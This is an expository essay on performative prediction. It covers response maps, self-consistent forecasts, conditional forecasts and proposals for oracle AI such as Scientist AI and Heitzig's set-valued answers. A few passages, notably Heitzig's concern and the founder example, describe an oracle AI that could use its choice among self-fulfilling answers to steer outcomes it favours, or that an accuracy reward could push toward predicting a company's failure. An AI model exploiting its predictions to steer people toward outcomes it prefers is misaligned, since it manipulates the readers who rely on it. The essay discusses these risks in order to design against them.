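# Reporting how an outcome depends on the forecast instead of a single forecast

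## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

People act on forecasts, and their actions sometimes change the outcome. For example, an agricultural economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise a little. Philosophers of science have argued over this example since the 1960s, and *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) opens with it. Other forecasts help to make themselves true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a video site whose model predicts that a visitor will like a clip. The site therefore displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click. Performative prediction is the usual name for prediction in which the forecast, or the model behind it, affects the outcome, and for the branch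 of machine learning that studies it.

Unlike a rain forecast, an election forecast can change the chance it reports. If a forecaster privately estimates a candidate's chance of winning at 60%, and publishing that number would lower the chance to 55%, then 60% is correct only if she doesn't publish it. One option is to publish how the outcome depends on the forecast, as a table or curve that gives what would happen after each possible announcement. The two main alternatives are to look for a number that stays correct after it is published, and to forecast as if nobody would read the forecast. Comparing the three requires an exact description of the dependence, which economists had by 1954.

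### The response map

A forecaster announces a number p between 0 and 1, which may be the probability of an event or the share of people who will do something. The response map, R, is a function that maps each possible announcement to the outcome (or the probability of the outcome) that would follow it, though the forecaster will make only one announcement. For example, R(0.3) is what would happen after an announcement of 0.3.

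The curve does not include the case where the forecaster says nothing. R(0) is what would follow if she publicly declared the event impossible. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) makes this distinction between private predictions, which have no effect on events, and public ones, which can affect them.

A self-consistent forecast is an announcement that proves true once made. It satisfies p = R(p), which makes it a fixed point of R. On a graph of outcomes against announcements, the self-consistent forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use this as their standard of honesty, by which the report should equal what the forecaster believes will happen given that she has made that report. They do so because a reader who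 hears p learns nothing reliable about the event if the gap between p and R(p) could be any size.

(Machine learning has its own version of R, the distribution map, with a whole predictive model in place of the number p and a whole distribution of data in place of the outcome.)

### Three small maps

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a charity appeal will reach its target. Some donors give regardless, and others give more readily to an appeal that looks likely to succeed. If the newspaper publishes p, the appeal's chance of success is R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, so a forecast of 0 gives it a 20% chance and a forecast of 1 gives it a 70% chance. The only self-consistent forecast, meaning one that equals the probability it produces, is 0.4, the solution to p = 0.2 + 0.5p. If the newspaper starts at 1 and keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that the last one produced, it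 will publish 1, 0.7, 0.55, 0.475 and so on. The distance from 0.4 halves each time because the slope of the line is 0.5. More generally, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one self-consistent forecast whenever the map multiplies the distance between any two forecasts by no more than some fixed number below 1.

The second map shows how turnout at a party depends on the forecast turnout. Everyone comes if the forecast is at least half, and otherwise nobody does. A forecast of 0.7 is therefore too low, because everyone comes, and a forecast of 0.3 is too high, because nobody does. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are both self-consistent.

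In the third case, drivers like a bridge only when it is quiet. All of them take it if the announced forecast is that fewer than half will, and none do otherwise, so no forecast can come true. Announcing exactly half gives the smallest error, which is still half of all drivers.

The bridge example shows the problem of nonexistence, where no forecast may be self-consistent. The party example shows the problem of selection, where more than one forecast is self-consistent. Selection is in some ways the more awkward problem, because accuracy can't determine which forecast to choose. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would both prove perfectly accurate, but announcing 0 would stop the party from happening.

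The party map jumps, but smooth maps can have several self-consistent values too. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, while readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. Their map is

R(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

and the product vanishes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of those announcements proves true. They differ in how they stand up to small errors. An announcement of 0.7 produces a probability of about 0.72, further from 0.6 than the announcement was, so a paper that kept correcting itself would drift up towards 0.9. From 0.5 it would drift down towards 0.1. The honest forecast could thus be a 10% chance of a run or a 90% chance, and nothing in the bank's books decides between them.

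*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) traces the contrast to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as in traffic jams. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. The small maps fit this distinction, since the bridge has only hermits and the party only trackers. Palacio-Vera finds that in a crowd of only trackers, a public forecast that everyone believes can come true even where no correct private forecast was available, because the announcement creates the expectation that everyone acts on.

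### The proofs of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in a 1928 thesis that any economic forecast published with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that altered the outcome. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, and he thought predictions about social life generally faced the same difficulty.

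Two replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers base their expectations partly on a published price forecast. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a poll may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). All three asked whether some forecast would come true with its influence included, rather than how to prevent that influence. To answer, they treated the outcome as a function of the announcement, the function R.

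When the forecast is a single number and R is continuous, a graph shows why a self-consistent forecast must exist. The graph is a square, with announcements from 0 to 1 along the bottom and outcomes from 0 to 1 up the side. The outcome equals the announcement along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because R(0) cannot be less than 0. It ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because R(1) cannot exceed 1. A continuous curve between these two points must touch the diagonal, and any point where it does is a self-consistent forecast. For forecasts made up of several numbers, such as the probabilities of three or more outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a self-consistent forecast if R is a continuous map from a suitable bounded set, such as the set of all probability distributions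 over the outcomes, back into that set.

The proof requires continuity, which means that the graph can be drawn without lifting the pencil. A small change in the announcement must never cause a sudden jump in the outcome. The bridge map is not continuous, because it jumps from 1 to 0 at one half. The jump crosses the diagonal without touching it, so the map has no self-consistent value. The party map also jumps at one half but has two self-consistent values, so continuity is sufficient for a self-consistent value to exist but not necessary.

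The lack of any accurate forecast is a practical worry where a crowd switches together, for instance because everyone follows the same app or the same rule. In the bridge example, the outcome jumps because every driver has the same threshold. Suppose instead that the thresholds of 1,000 drivers are spread out, so that one stays away once the forecast share reaches 1%, another at 1.1%, and so on. The outcome then falls in steps of a thousandth as the forecast rises. It may still never exactly equal the forecast, because drivers come in whole numbers, but some forecast will be right to within a thousandth, which is close enough in practice.

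The 1954 theorem is sound, but later writers disagree about how often its conditions hold in practice. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, restated it as a claim that in most cases of self-defeating public prediction, at least one correct prediction exists in principle. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had already modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Harel likewise concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases.

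Another objection is that the self-consistent forecast may be hard to find even if it exists. Palacio-Vera points out that, to compute it, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation of the model, including how far suppliers will believe her. How far people believe a forecast matters a good deal. Suppose half of the donors who would have responded to the newspaper's forecast stop trusting the paper. The slope of the map falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the self-consistent forecast falls from 0.4 to about 0.27, although nothing about the charity has changed.

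In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) also notes that the early proofs showed that an accurate forecast exists but not how to find it, and then supplies a method. The method lets the forecaster randomise, so it doesn't require continuity. At the bridge, she could toss a coin each morning to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.50. The first fills the bridge and the second empties it, so over many days the average share of drivers is 0.5 and the average forecast is 0.495. These averages differ by only 0.005, but the forecast is wrong by about 0.5 every day. Perdomo proves that a forecast can pass every test of calibration, meaning that outcomes match announcements on average, and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

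Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani drew the response map R to prove that there is a forecast that stays correct after it is published. They intended the public to see only that forecast, and the proposal to publish R itself came later.

### Setting a forecast and observing one

R(p) is what would happen if the forecaster announced p. This can differ greatly from what usually happens when forecasters announce p, though the two are easy to confuse.

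Suppose a town office forecasts attendance at a weekly picnic, but nobody reads the forecasts. The office forecasts that 80% of the town will come when it is sunny and 20% when it rains, and it is always right. Half the picnic days are sunny, so attendance averages 50%. In the records, high forecasts always go with high attendance, but only because the weather affects both. If the office ignored the weather and forecast 80% every week, attendance would still average 50%, because the true response map is flat. Someone who studied the records might wrongly conclude that the forecasts draw the crowd.

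To mark the difference, researchers who study causes write do(x) for an intervention that sets a variable to the value x, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. The probability of a full picnic given a forecast of 80% describes the days on which the office happened to forecast 80%. The probability given do(forecast = 80%) describes what would happen if someone made the office announce 80% regardless of the weather. The response map consists of probabilities of the second kind. Past forecasts do not reveal it directly, because competent forecasters base their announcements on the same facts that drive the outcome.

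An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning predictions without regard to what people would have done anyway. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, did so with predictions that they attributed to an AI system, although no AI predicted anyone's choice. Their game comes from Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Box A holds one dollar. Box B holds three dollars if the prediction is that the player will take Box B alone, and nothing if the prediction is that the player will take both. The contents are fixed before the player chooses, so taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking Box B alone.

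Merely mentioning an AI predictor changed what people did. In a study of 601 participants, 15.3% took Box B alone when a random generator had supposedly filled it. When an AI system had supposedly filled it, 45.0% did, or 42.0% among people who had first chatted with a chatbot. In written scenarios about job interviews, phone plans and freelance work, predictions by human experts also changed people's choices, somewhat more than predictions by AI did.

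Naito and Shirado's fourth study, with 201 participants, came closer to a response map. Each person played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had "predicted". One randomly chosen group was always told Box B alone, and the other was always told both boxes. Although the predictions never changed, the share of choices that matched them rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Nearly all of the rise came from the group that was always told both boxes, where fewer and fewer people took Box B alone.

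Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but a simpler explanation is that players in that group found Box B empty every time and may have learned to take the dollar. The fourth study had no random-generator group to separate the two explanations. Either way, the assigned predictions changed behaviour, and the results give two rough points on a response map for the final round. About half of the players took Box B alone when the prediction was set to Box B alone, compared with 30.6% when it was set to both boxes.

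## The case for publishing the dependence

A forecaster who knows the response map can publish it instead of looking for one number that will stay true. At the bridge, she would tell drivers that all of them will take it if she forecasts a share below half, and that none of them will if she forecasts half or more. Both statements are true, although any single share she could forecast would be false.

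Some people who want forecasters to report the dependence mean the response map, which gives the outcome R(p) that would follow if the forecaster announced p. Others mean a conditional forecast, which gives the outcome for each action people might take, such as few cases if the government orders social distancing and many if it doesn't. The two require different knowledge and suit different situations.

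### Listing outcomes by announcement

The map R has a value at every forecast p, even when no forecast is self-consistent, meaning that no p solves p = R(p). The bridge is such a case, so it has a true map even though any single forecast of its traffic would be wrong. Perdomo's coin-tossing forecaster matches the traffic only on average, whereas the map is right every day.

In the party example, forecasts of 0 and 1 would each come true, so a forecaster who must give one number decides whether the party happens. If she publishes the map instead, she reports both outcomes without choosing between them. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe the same difficulty for an oracle, meaning an AI system that only answers questions. If people trust the oracle enough, they buy shares when it forecasts rising prices and sell when it forecasts falling prices,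 so either forecast comes true. To choose the better forecast for humanity, the oracle would need a view of what is good for people, and the reason for building an oracle was to avoid having to give an AI system such a view.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle answers 0.1, her chance of success becomes 0.1, and if it answers 0.9, her chance becomes 0.9. An answer of 0.8 is also self-fulfilling, but only precariously. Whichever number the oracle gives affects the company's chances, and her question gives it no basis for choosing among them.

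Heitzig rejects a simpler way to avoid the choice, which is to list every outcome that could follow some announcement or other, as nearly uninformative. The list would be the same for the bridge and the party, since in both cases either everyone comes or nobody does. It would leave out the useful information, which is which outcome follows each announcement: a high forecast fills the party but empties the bridge.

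The map is informative even when exactly one forecast is self-consistent. The charity appeal has a self-consistent forecast of 0.4. A second appeal, whose donors never read newspapers, could have a chance of 0.4 whatever anyone publishes. An honest newspaper that may print only one number would print 0.4 for both. The maps show that the first appeal's chance could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 depending on what the newspaper prints, while the second's stays at 0.4.

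A forecaster who calculates a self-consistent number needs the whole curve showing how the outcome depends on the forecast, so it isn't excessive to ask her for it. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the expert knows this dependence and that the person who asks for the forecast doesn't. Heitzig proposes a self-consistent set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule, and he also starts from an estimate of what would follow each hypothetical answer. On these assumptions, a forecaster who publishes only one number withholds most of what she worked out.

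This argument doesn't cover every forecaster. The newspaper in the charity example could reach 0.4 by repeatedly correcting its last forecast, without learning the slope of the map. It would then have a self-consistent forecast but no curve to publish. It also couldn't say what would happen if it changed its method, which someone choosing between predictive models wants to know. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) argues that, to foresee the effects of a future machine learning model, its developers need to know how predictions cause outcomes.

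At least one current AI design would use a model to answer questions of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes Scientist AI, a system built around a model trained only to predict. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the model to estimate how likely certain harms are if the system releases it and if the system stays silent. If releasing the answer raises the odds of harm by more than a set factor, the system gives no prediction. The guardrail compares one entry of a response map with what happens after silence, which the curve R leaves out. Silence would be a useful extra row in any published map. However, the guardrail doesn't publish its comparison, so the design shows a use for the map but not how readers would respond to it.

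### Listing outcomes by action

Most announcements change an outcome by changing what somebody does. The response map covers both steps, from announcement to action and from action to outcome. A conditional forecast covers only the second step, so it requires the forecaster to know much less. An epidemiologist may know how distancing affects the spread of a virus but not how ministers respond to alarming forecasts. She can still forecast cases with and without distancing, even though she can't draw the response map.

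However, a conditional forecast requires an action that is distinct from the outcome, and the bridge example has no such action. If the outcome is the share of drivers who take the bridge, a forecast conditional on what drivers do amounts to "if everyone takes the bridge, everyone will take it". A forecast of the crossing time for each number of drivers would be useful, but it would answer a different question. The party example has the same problem, as does an election forecast that sways voters. When a crowd's reactions add up to the outcome, only the response map works. Conditional forecasts work best when the forecast affects the outcome through a few identifiable decisions.

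Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single prediction is right for these patients. If the model predicts 70% or less, they get no extra care and 90% of them die. If it predicts more than 70%, they get the care and 20% die.

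Retraining the model on its own results doesn't help, because its predictions swing back and forth across the threshold. The most accurate single prediction is exactly 70%, because that is the highest number that doesn't trigger extra care. It is off by only 20 percentage points, but it leads to the most deaths because the patients go without that care.

Hudson's remedy is to ask for a prediction for each action that someone could take in response. The prediction influences the outcome only through that response. Once the forecaster specifies the response, no influence remains. For these patients, the conditional forecast is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Both numbers are right at the same time, and together they show the staff that extra care would save 70 patients in every 100. (Whether a forecaster paid for accuracy would report both numbers honestly is another matter, and it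 is the main subject of Hudson's paper.)

Others have reached the same remedy from a different complaint. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue that the trouble with an ordinary forecast is its ambiguity more than its influence. Let Y¹ be what happens to a patient if the hospital admits her and Y⁰ what happens if it sends her home. Let D be 1 if it admits her and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary forecast aims at

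Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D),

so it mixes the two outcomes according to a guess about what the doctors will do.

One example comes from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. A model gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients, which is odd because both diseases affect the lungs. It did so because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well. Suppose that an asthmatic's risk is 5% in intensive care and 30% at home, and that hospitals admit 90% of asthmatics to intensive care and send the rest home. The forecast is then 7.5%, which is accurate for a patient whom doctors treat as usual. A doctor who thinks the risk is that low whatever the treatment will send the patient home, where her risk is 30%, four times the forecast. Reporting the two risks separately prevents that mistake.

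Separate numbers also help people who disagree about goals. In another of Zezulka and Genin's examples, officials must decide which unemployed workers get a place on a training course. Some want to train the people who would benefit most, and others want to train those with the worst prospects. Suppose one worker has an 80% risk of long-term unemployment without training and 75% with it, while another has a 60% risk without training and 30% with it. Officials who want the most benefit would train the second worker, and those who put the worst prospects first would train the first. They still disagree, but both groups can use the same four numbers to see what they would give up in a compromise. In some cases, both groups can support the same choice. In earlier work on Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that training tended to help high-risk workers more, so both groups could support giving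 them the places. Officials could not have learned this from a single risk score for each worker.

### What makes a conditional forecast correct

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, turn the idea into a theory. They start with a single forecast F, which is a probability distribution over an outcome Y. It is correct if

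F = P(Y | do(F)),

that is, if F equals the distribution that results when someone sets the forecast to F. This is the self-consistent forecast again, written for whole distributions.

A conditional forecast contains one such distribution for each value of another variable, A, which may be a policy or a decision. Their example of one in real use is the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projects global temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution. Each row of a conditional forecast has its own standard of correctness:

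- A forecast is *observationally correct* if it is right for every value of A that has some chance of occurring once the forecast is out.
- It is *counterfactually correct* if it is right for every value that has no chance of occurring. Those rows must match what would have happened if someone had set A to that value.

A correct conditional forecast contains some predictions that get tested and others that don't. Which ones get tested depends on the forecast itself, because it influences what people do. If it frightens a government into distancing, no data will ever show whether its prediction for "no distancing" was right.

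Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a simple epidemic in which there are always few cases with distancing and many without it. First, the forecaster publishes a single number, the probability of many cases, and the government orders distancing if the number is above one half. If she publishes 0.8, the government orders distancing and there are few cases, so the true probability was 0. If she publishes 0.3, the government does nothing and there are many cases, so the true probability was 1. No number is correct, for the same reason as at the bridge, because every number above one half leads to a true probability of 0 and every other number leads to 1.

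Now she publishes two numbers, the probability of many cases without distancing and the probability with it, and the government takes whichever action has the lower number. The correct forecast is 1 without distancing and 0 with it. The government therefore orders distancing, and there are few cases. The forecast is observationally correct because its probability was 0 for the action the government took, and counterfactually correct because there would have been many cases without distancing.

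A forecast can meet one of the two standards without meeting the other. Suppose she publishes 0.3 without distancing and 0 with it, when the first number should have been 1. The government still orders distancing and there are still few cases, so her forecast is observationally correct and nothing that happens will reveal the error. An error that changes the government's decision is easier to catch. If she swaps the two numbers, the government does not order distancing, and the resulting epidemic shows that her forecast was wrong.

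The government follows a different rule in the second half of the example, but the rule has no bearing on whether the conditional forecast is correct. The correct forecast would still be 1 and 0 if ministers tossed a coin or always chose the action with the higher number, because the forecast affects whether the government orders distancing but not what distancing does.

Boeken and colleagues call a target with this property forecast-invariant. In symbols,

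P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

which means that once we know A, the distribution of the outcome is the same whatever forecast anyone published. If the target is forecast-invariant, then P(Y | A) is itself a correct forecast, and it is the only one. This deals with selection as well as nonexistence. The forecaster can't choose among several true answers, because there is just one.

### When conditioning is enough

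Forecast-invariance depends on how the forecast affects the outcome. Researchers describe this with a causal graph, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In the epidemic example, one arrow runs from the forecast to distancing and another from distancing to cases.

A test called d-separation shows whether one variable can still carry information about another once we know the value of a third. To apply it, we trace every path between the first two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. If every path is blocked, the two are d-separated. The way the arrows meet along a path determines what blocks it.

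The simplest case is a chain, such as forecast → distancing → cases. Knowing the middle variable blocks the chain. Once we know whether the government ordered distancing, also knowing the forecast doesn't help us infer cases.

A common cause, such as the weather at the town picnic, works the same way. Once we know the weather, the forecast adds no information about attendance.

A common effect works the opposite way. Suppose a college admits only students who are good at mathematics or music, and the two talents are unrelated in the population. If we know that an admitted student is bad at mathematics, we can conclude that she is good at music. A path through a common effect is blocked until we learn about that effect or something it causes.

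Theorem 1 in Boeken and colleagues' paper links d-separation to the existence of correct forecasts. Take any causal graph of the kind they consider, and all the models of the world that fit it. The following four statements are then either all true or all false:

1. Given A, the graph d-separates the forecast from the outcome.
2. In every model that fits the graph, the target is forecast-invariant.
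3. In every such model, a correct conditional forecast exists.
4. In every such model, an observationally correct conditional forecast exists.

The theorem applies even to a forecaster who only wants to be right about what actually happens and doesn't care about untested branches. If she knows only the graph, she has no guarantee of being right even about that without d-separation.

One direction of the proof is short. If A separates the forecast from the outcome, then P(Y | A) doesn't depend on the forecast, and the forecaster can report it. The other direction needs a counterexample for every graph in which separation fails. The main version of the theory rules out hidden common causes, so separation can fail only if some chain of causes runs from the forecast to the outcome without passing through A. The proof constructs the counterexample by making the forecast defeat itself through that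 chain.

The epidemic example can be adapted to show how. Citizens now read the forecast too, and they all stay at home if any row gives many cases as certain. Otherwise they all go out. The government tosses a coin to decide whether to order distancing, but the order has no effect. If everyone stays at home, there are few cases whichever way the coin lands, so any row that gave many cases as certain is wrong. If everyone goes out, there are certain to be many cases, so every row is wrong because none gave this as certain. No conditional forecast can therefore be right for both results of the coin toss.

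The forecaster can fix this by letting A be a set of variables, with a separate row for each combination of whether the government orders distancing and whether citizens stay at home. These four rows block both routes from the forecast to the outcome, so a correct forecast exists again. But the table grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no reactions require 1,024 rows, and most of those combinations will never occur.

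An unblocked route removes the guarantee, but a correct forecast may still exist. If citizens respond to the forecast without sudden jumps, Brouwer's theorem can still show that one exists, as it did for single forecasts in 1954. The forecaster must then look again for a self-consistent answer, with the added work of finding one for all the rows together, and she may find several. Boeken and colleagues themselves warn that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

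The response map doesn't require this condition. It describes the total effect of an announcement, through the government, the citizens and any other route, so it exists whatever the graph looks like. But the forecaster has to know how everyone reacts to what she says, which she could ignore when making a conditional forecast.

### What remains open

A conditional forecast doesn't include which action people will take. The epidemic forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct, but a hospital manager ordering beds for next month can't use it until she knows what the government will do. In Hudson's intensive care unit, if staff give extra care to a share q of the patients, the overall death rate is 0.9 − 0.7q, which is 55% at q = 0.5. Zezulka and Genin accept that gamblers and insurers want a single number like this, since they are betting on the result and have no say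 in the treatment.

If a forecaster added her own estimate of q, she would be publishing a single forecast of the death rate, and the staff might change q after reading it. If she leaves her estimate out, the insurer has to guess q.

The response map has the same gap, because it doesn't show which announcement the forecaster will make. A caterer who has read the party map still needs the forecast to know how much food to buy. If the forecaster publishes the map and never announces a number, the caterer can't look up the turnout, because the map has no entry for publishing the map itself.

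## The case for one self-consistent answer chosen by a fixed rule

The caterer needs a number, and a forecaster who has worked out how turnout at the party depends on her forecast can give one. She looks for a forecast that would prove true once announced, and publishes only that. If several would prove true, she chooses among them by a rule she adopted before she saw them.

Bengio and colleagues plan to do this in Scientist AI, where code outside the trained model decides what to release. The code looks for a number q that satisfies

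q = Q(event | do(release q)),

where the right-hand side is the model's estimate of the event's probability if the system releases q. This is the equation p = R(p) again, with an estimate of R in place of R. If several numbers satisfy it, the code chooses by written criteria that people can audit, for example by preferring the safer one. If no number does, the code can release one that comes close to the smallest possible error. At the bridge that number is one half, which would leave the bridge empty.

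### What readers would do with a map

One reason to publish a single answer is that people often act on what they expect others to do. Suppose the party's hosts publish the map and nothing else. Every guest learns that everyone will come if the forecast is at least half, but there is no forecast. A guest who wants to go only if others go must guess what they expect, while they are guessing about her. Half the guests may expect everyone to come and half may expect no one, and both groups will be wrong. If the hosts announce that everyone will come, guests no longer have to guess what the others expect.

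A forecaster who reports a map also leaves each reader to do a calculation that the forecaster could do once for everyone. A reader of the charity map must solve p = 0.2 + 0.5p to find the forecast that stays true when all donors believe it. This is easy because the map is a straight line and the forecast is a single number. Calculating a price forecast that accounts for how a whole market will react to it is much harder, and few traders would get the same answer.

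The remaining reason concerns the forecaster's freedom to choose among answers that would all come true. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this freedom to bring about outcomes it favours. A rule laid down in advance is supposed to remove the freedom. The answers would still influence people, which Heitzig accepts because people consult an oracle in order to act on what they learn.

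### The founder's three true answers

In Heitzig's example of the founder and her investors, announcing a 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 chance of success makes that the true chance. Under his formula for the curve, the slope is about 0.49 near 0.1, 1.17 near 0.8 and 0.79 near 0.9. Small errors therefore shrink near 0.1 and 0.9 but grow near 0.8, as they did near 0.6 in the bank-run example.

The three answers lead to very different futures for the company, and the founder's question gives no reason to prefer one, so Heitzig counts any choice among them as an act.

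Rewarding the oracle for accuracy doesn't make it neutral between self-consistent answers. If an event has probability p and the oracle announces p, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.16 when p is 0.8. If 0.1 and 0.8 were the only self-consistent answers, an oracle that minimised its error would announce 0.1 and the company would probably fail, because a 90% chance of failure is easier to predict than an 80% chance of success.

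Oesterheld and colleagues describe a way to avoid this incentive by correcting the forecast repeatedly, as the newspaper did with its charity forecast. At each step the forecaster treats the outcome probabilities as fixed, so she reaches a self-consistent forecast without optimising which one she reaches. On the founder's curve, a start at 0.4 leads through 0.31, 0.23 and 0.17 down to 0.1, while a start at 0.85 leads up to 0.9. The result therefore depends on the starting point, which someone has to choose.

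### Answering with a range

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities. Requiring only that the true probability lie in the set after the announcement is too weak. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this requirement, so the oracle must still choose between them. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 also meets it, whatever the question.

His stronger requirement takes account of how people use a range. A reader told "between 10% and 40%" may settle on 10%, or on the upper half of the range, and act on that. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if people act on the set C, with f(∅), for the empty set, standing for what happens if the oracle declines to answer. For any set C, Heitzig's operator F collects the results of every narrower reading:

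F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The oracle must report a set C for which F(C) = C. Then no reading of the answer can lead to an outcome outside C, and each value in C would result from some reading.

A larger set allows more readings, so enlarging C never removes anything from F(C). F therefore meets the condition of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which guarantees that F has a fixed point, a set C with F(C) = C, and that one fixed point lies inside all the others. The oracle reports this least fixed point. Unlike the 1954 proofs, the theorem doesn't require continuity, and it also singles out one solution to report.

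Suppose the forecast for the charity appeal has to be an interval, and the appeal has a 0.3 chance of succeeding if the newspaper prints nothing. The interval must contain 0.3, since some people won't act on any forecast. Readers who settle on 0.3 produce a chance of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, so the interval must also contain 0.35. Repeating the calculation gives 0.375, then 0.3875, and so on up to 0.4, where the process stops. The newspaper therefore prints "between 30% and 40%".

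Heitzig proves that this pattern holds under three conditions: the curve for single numbers has no jumps, it never falls as the announcement rises, and people told a range never react more extremely than they would to some single number in it. The answer is then the range from the no-information baseline (what would happen if the oracle declined to answer) to the self-consistent value that someone would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting the forecast.

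The founder's baseline is 0.4. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set consists of all values from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some separate points above them. With the restriction, Heitzig's formulas give the range 0.1 to 0.4, even though his example breaks the condition on reactions to ranges. If the oracle announces that range, her actual chance becomes about 22%.

This answer is correct and leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but it has drawbacks. In the charity example, exactly one number would stay correct once published, yet the rule still gives a range, because every permitted answer has to include the baseline. In the bridge example, the only permitted interval is 0 to 1, whatever the baseline, so drivers would learn nothing. A range also does little for people who need a specific number to plan around. The caterer, for example, can't order food for "between nobody and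 30%". Removing the oracle's discretion and giving people a common expectation are both reasons to choose one answer by a fixed rule, but Heitzig's construction does the first at the expense of the second.

The result also depends heavily on the baseline. If the founder's chance without an answer were 0.79, the range would be 0.1 to 0.79. If it were 0.81, just across the unstable value at 0.8, the range would be 0.81 to 0.9. Heitzig offers a variant that always includes every self-consistent number, which gives the founder a range of 0.1 to 0.9. He calls the choice between the two rules a real modelling decision. That choice still affects the founder, but the oracle's designers make it before anyone asks a question, so it is easier to audit than a choice made by the machine.

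### Why not report everything that could happen

The oracle would also have nothing to choose if it listed every probability that some announcement would produce. Heitzig finds this list nearly uninformative because it contains every answer that meets his stronger requirement, so it is at least as wide as the widest of them. He also objects that announcing the list generally does not reproduce it.

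The charity appeal illustrates both. Announcing forecasts from 0 to 1 produces chances from 0.2 to 0.7, so the newspaper would print "between 20% and 70%". But readers who believe that range will settle on a forecast between 0.2 and 0.7, and those forecasts produce chances between 0.3 and 0.55. The printed range therefore includes chances, such as 0.25 and 0.65, that cannot occur if readers believe it.

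These objections are sound against a bare list of outcomes, but they don't carry over to the response map, which keeps the link between each outcome and its announcement. "A forecast of 1 would give the appeal a 70% chance" doesn't suggest that 70% is likely, and it remains true if nobody ever announces 1. (Whether donors who had studied the map would still react as it describes is a separate question.)

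### Finding a self-consistent forecast by trial

Perdomo shows how a forecaster can reach a kind of self-consistency without knowing the map, if she makes many forecasts of the same type. Suppose she predicts heart disease for one patient after another. For each patient, she sees some facts x, such as age and smoking history, announces a probability p, and later observes the outcome y.

The theorem assumes that patients come at random from a fixed population and that outcomes lie in a bounded range. It allows the forecast to affect the outcome in any way, but not to affect x. For example, a risk score can make a patient stop smoking, but it can't change whether she smoked before.

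The forecaster picks a collection of tests. Each test is a weight c(x, p), and a forecast passes if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero. A weight of 1 for everybody tests whether forecasts match outcomes on average. A weight of 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else tests the same thing among smokers. Forecasts that pass every test in the collection are multicalibrated.

For each new patient, the method adds up past errors, giving more weight to those from similar patients and similar forecasts. It picks the forecast p at which this total is zero, or 0 or 1 if there is no such p. After n patients, it has n forecasting rules, one from each round, and its final forecaster draws one at random for each new case. Perdomo proves that the error on every test then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of patients halves it. For many collections of tests, the method takes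 little more computation than it would if forecasts had no influence.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the tests. If the only test at the bridge is that forecasts match traffic on average, the method alternates daily between forecasting that everyone will cross and that nobody will. These forecasts pass the test even though they are wrong about every driver every day. A second test, which weights each error by the forecast, catches this failure because the bridge is always empty when the forecast is high. To pass both tests, the forecasts have to stay close to one half.

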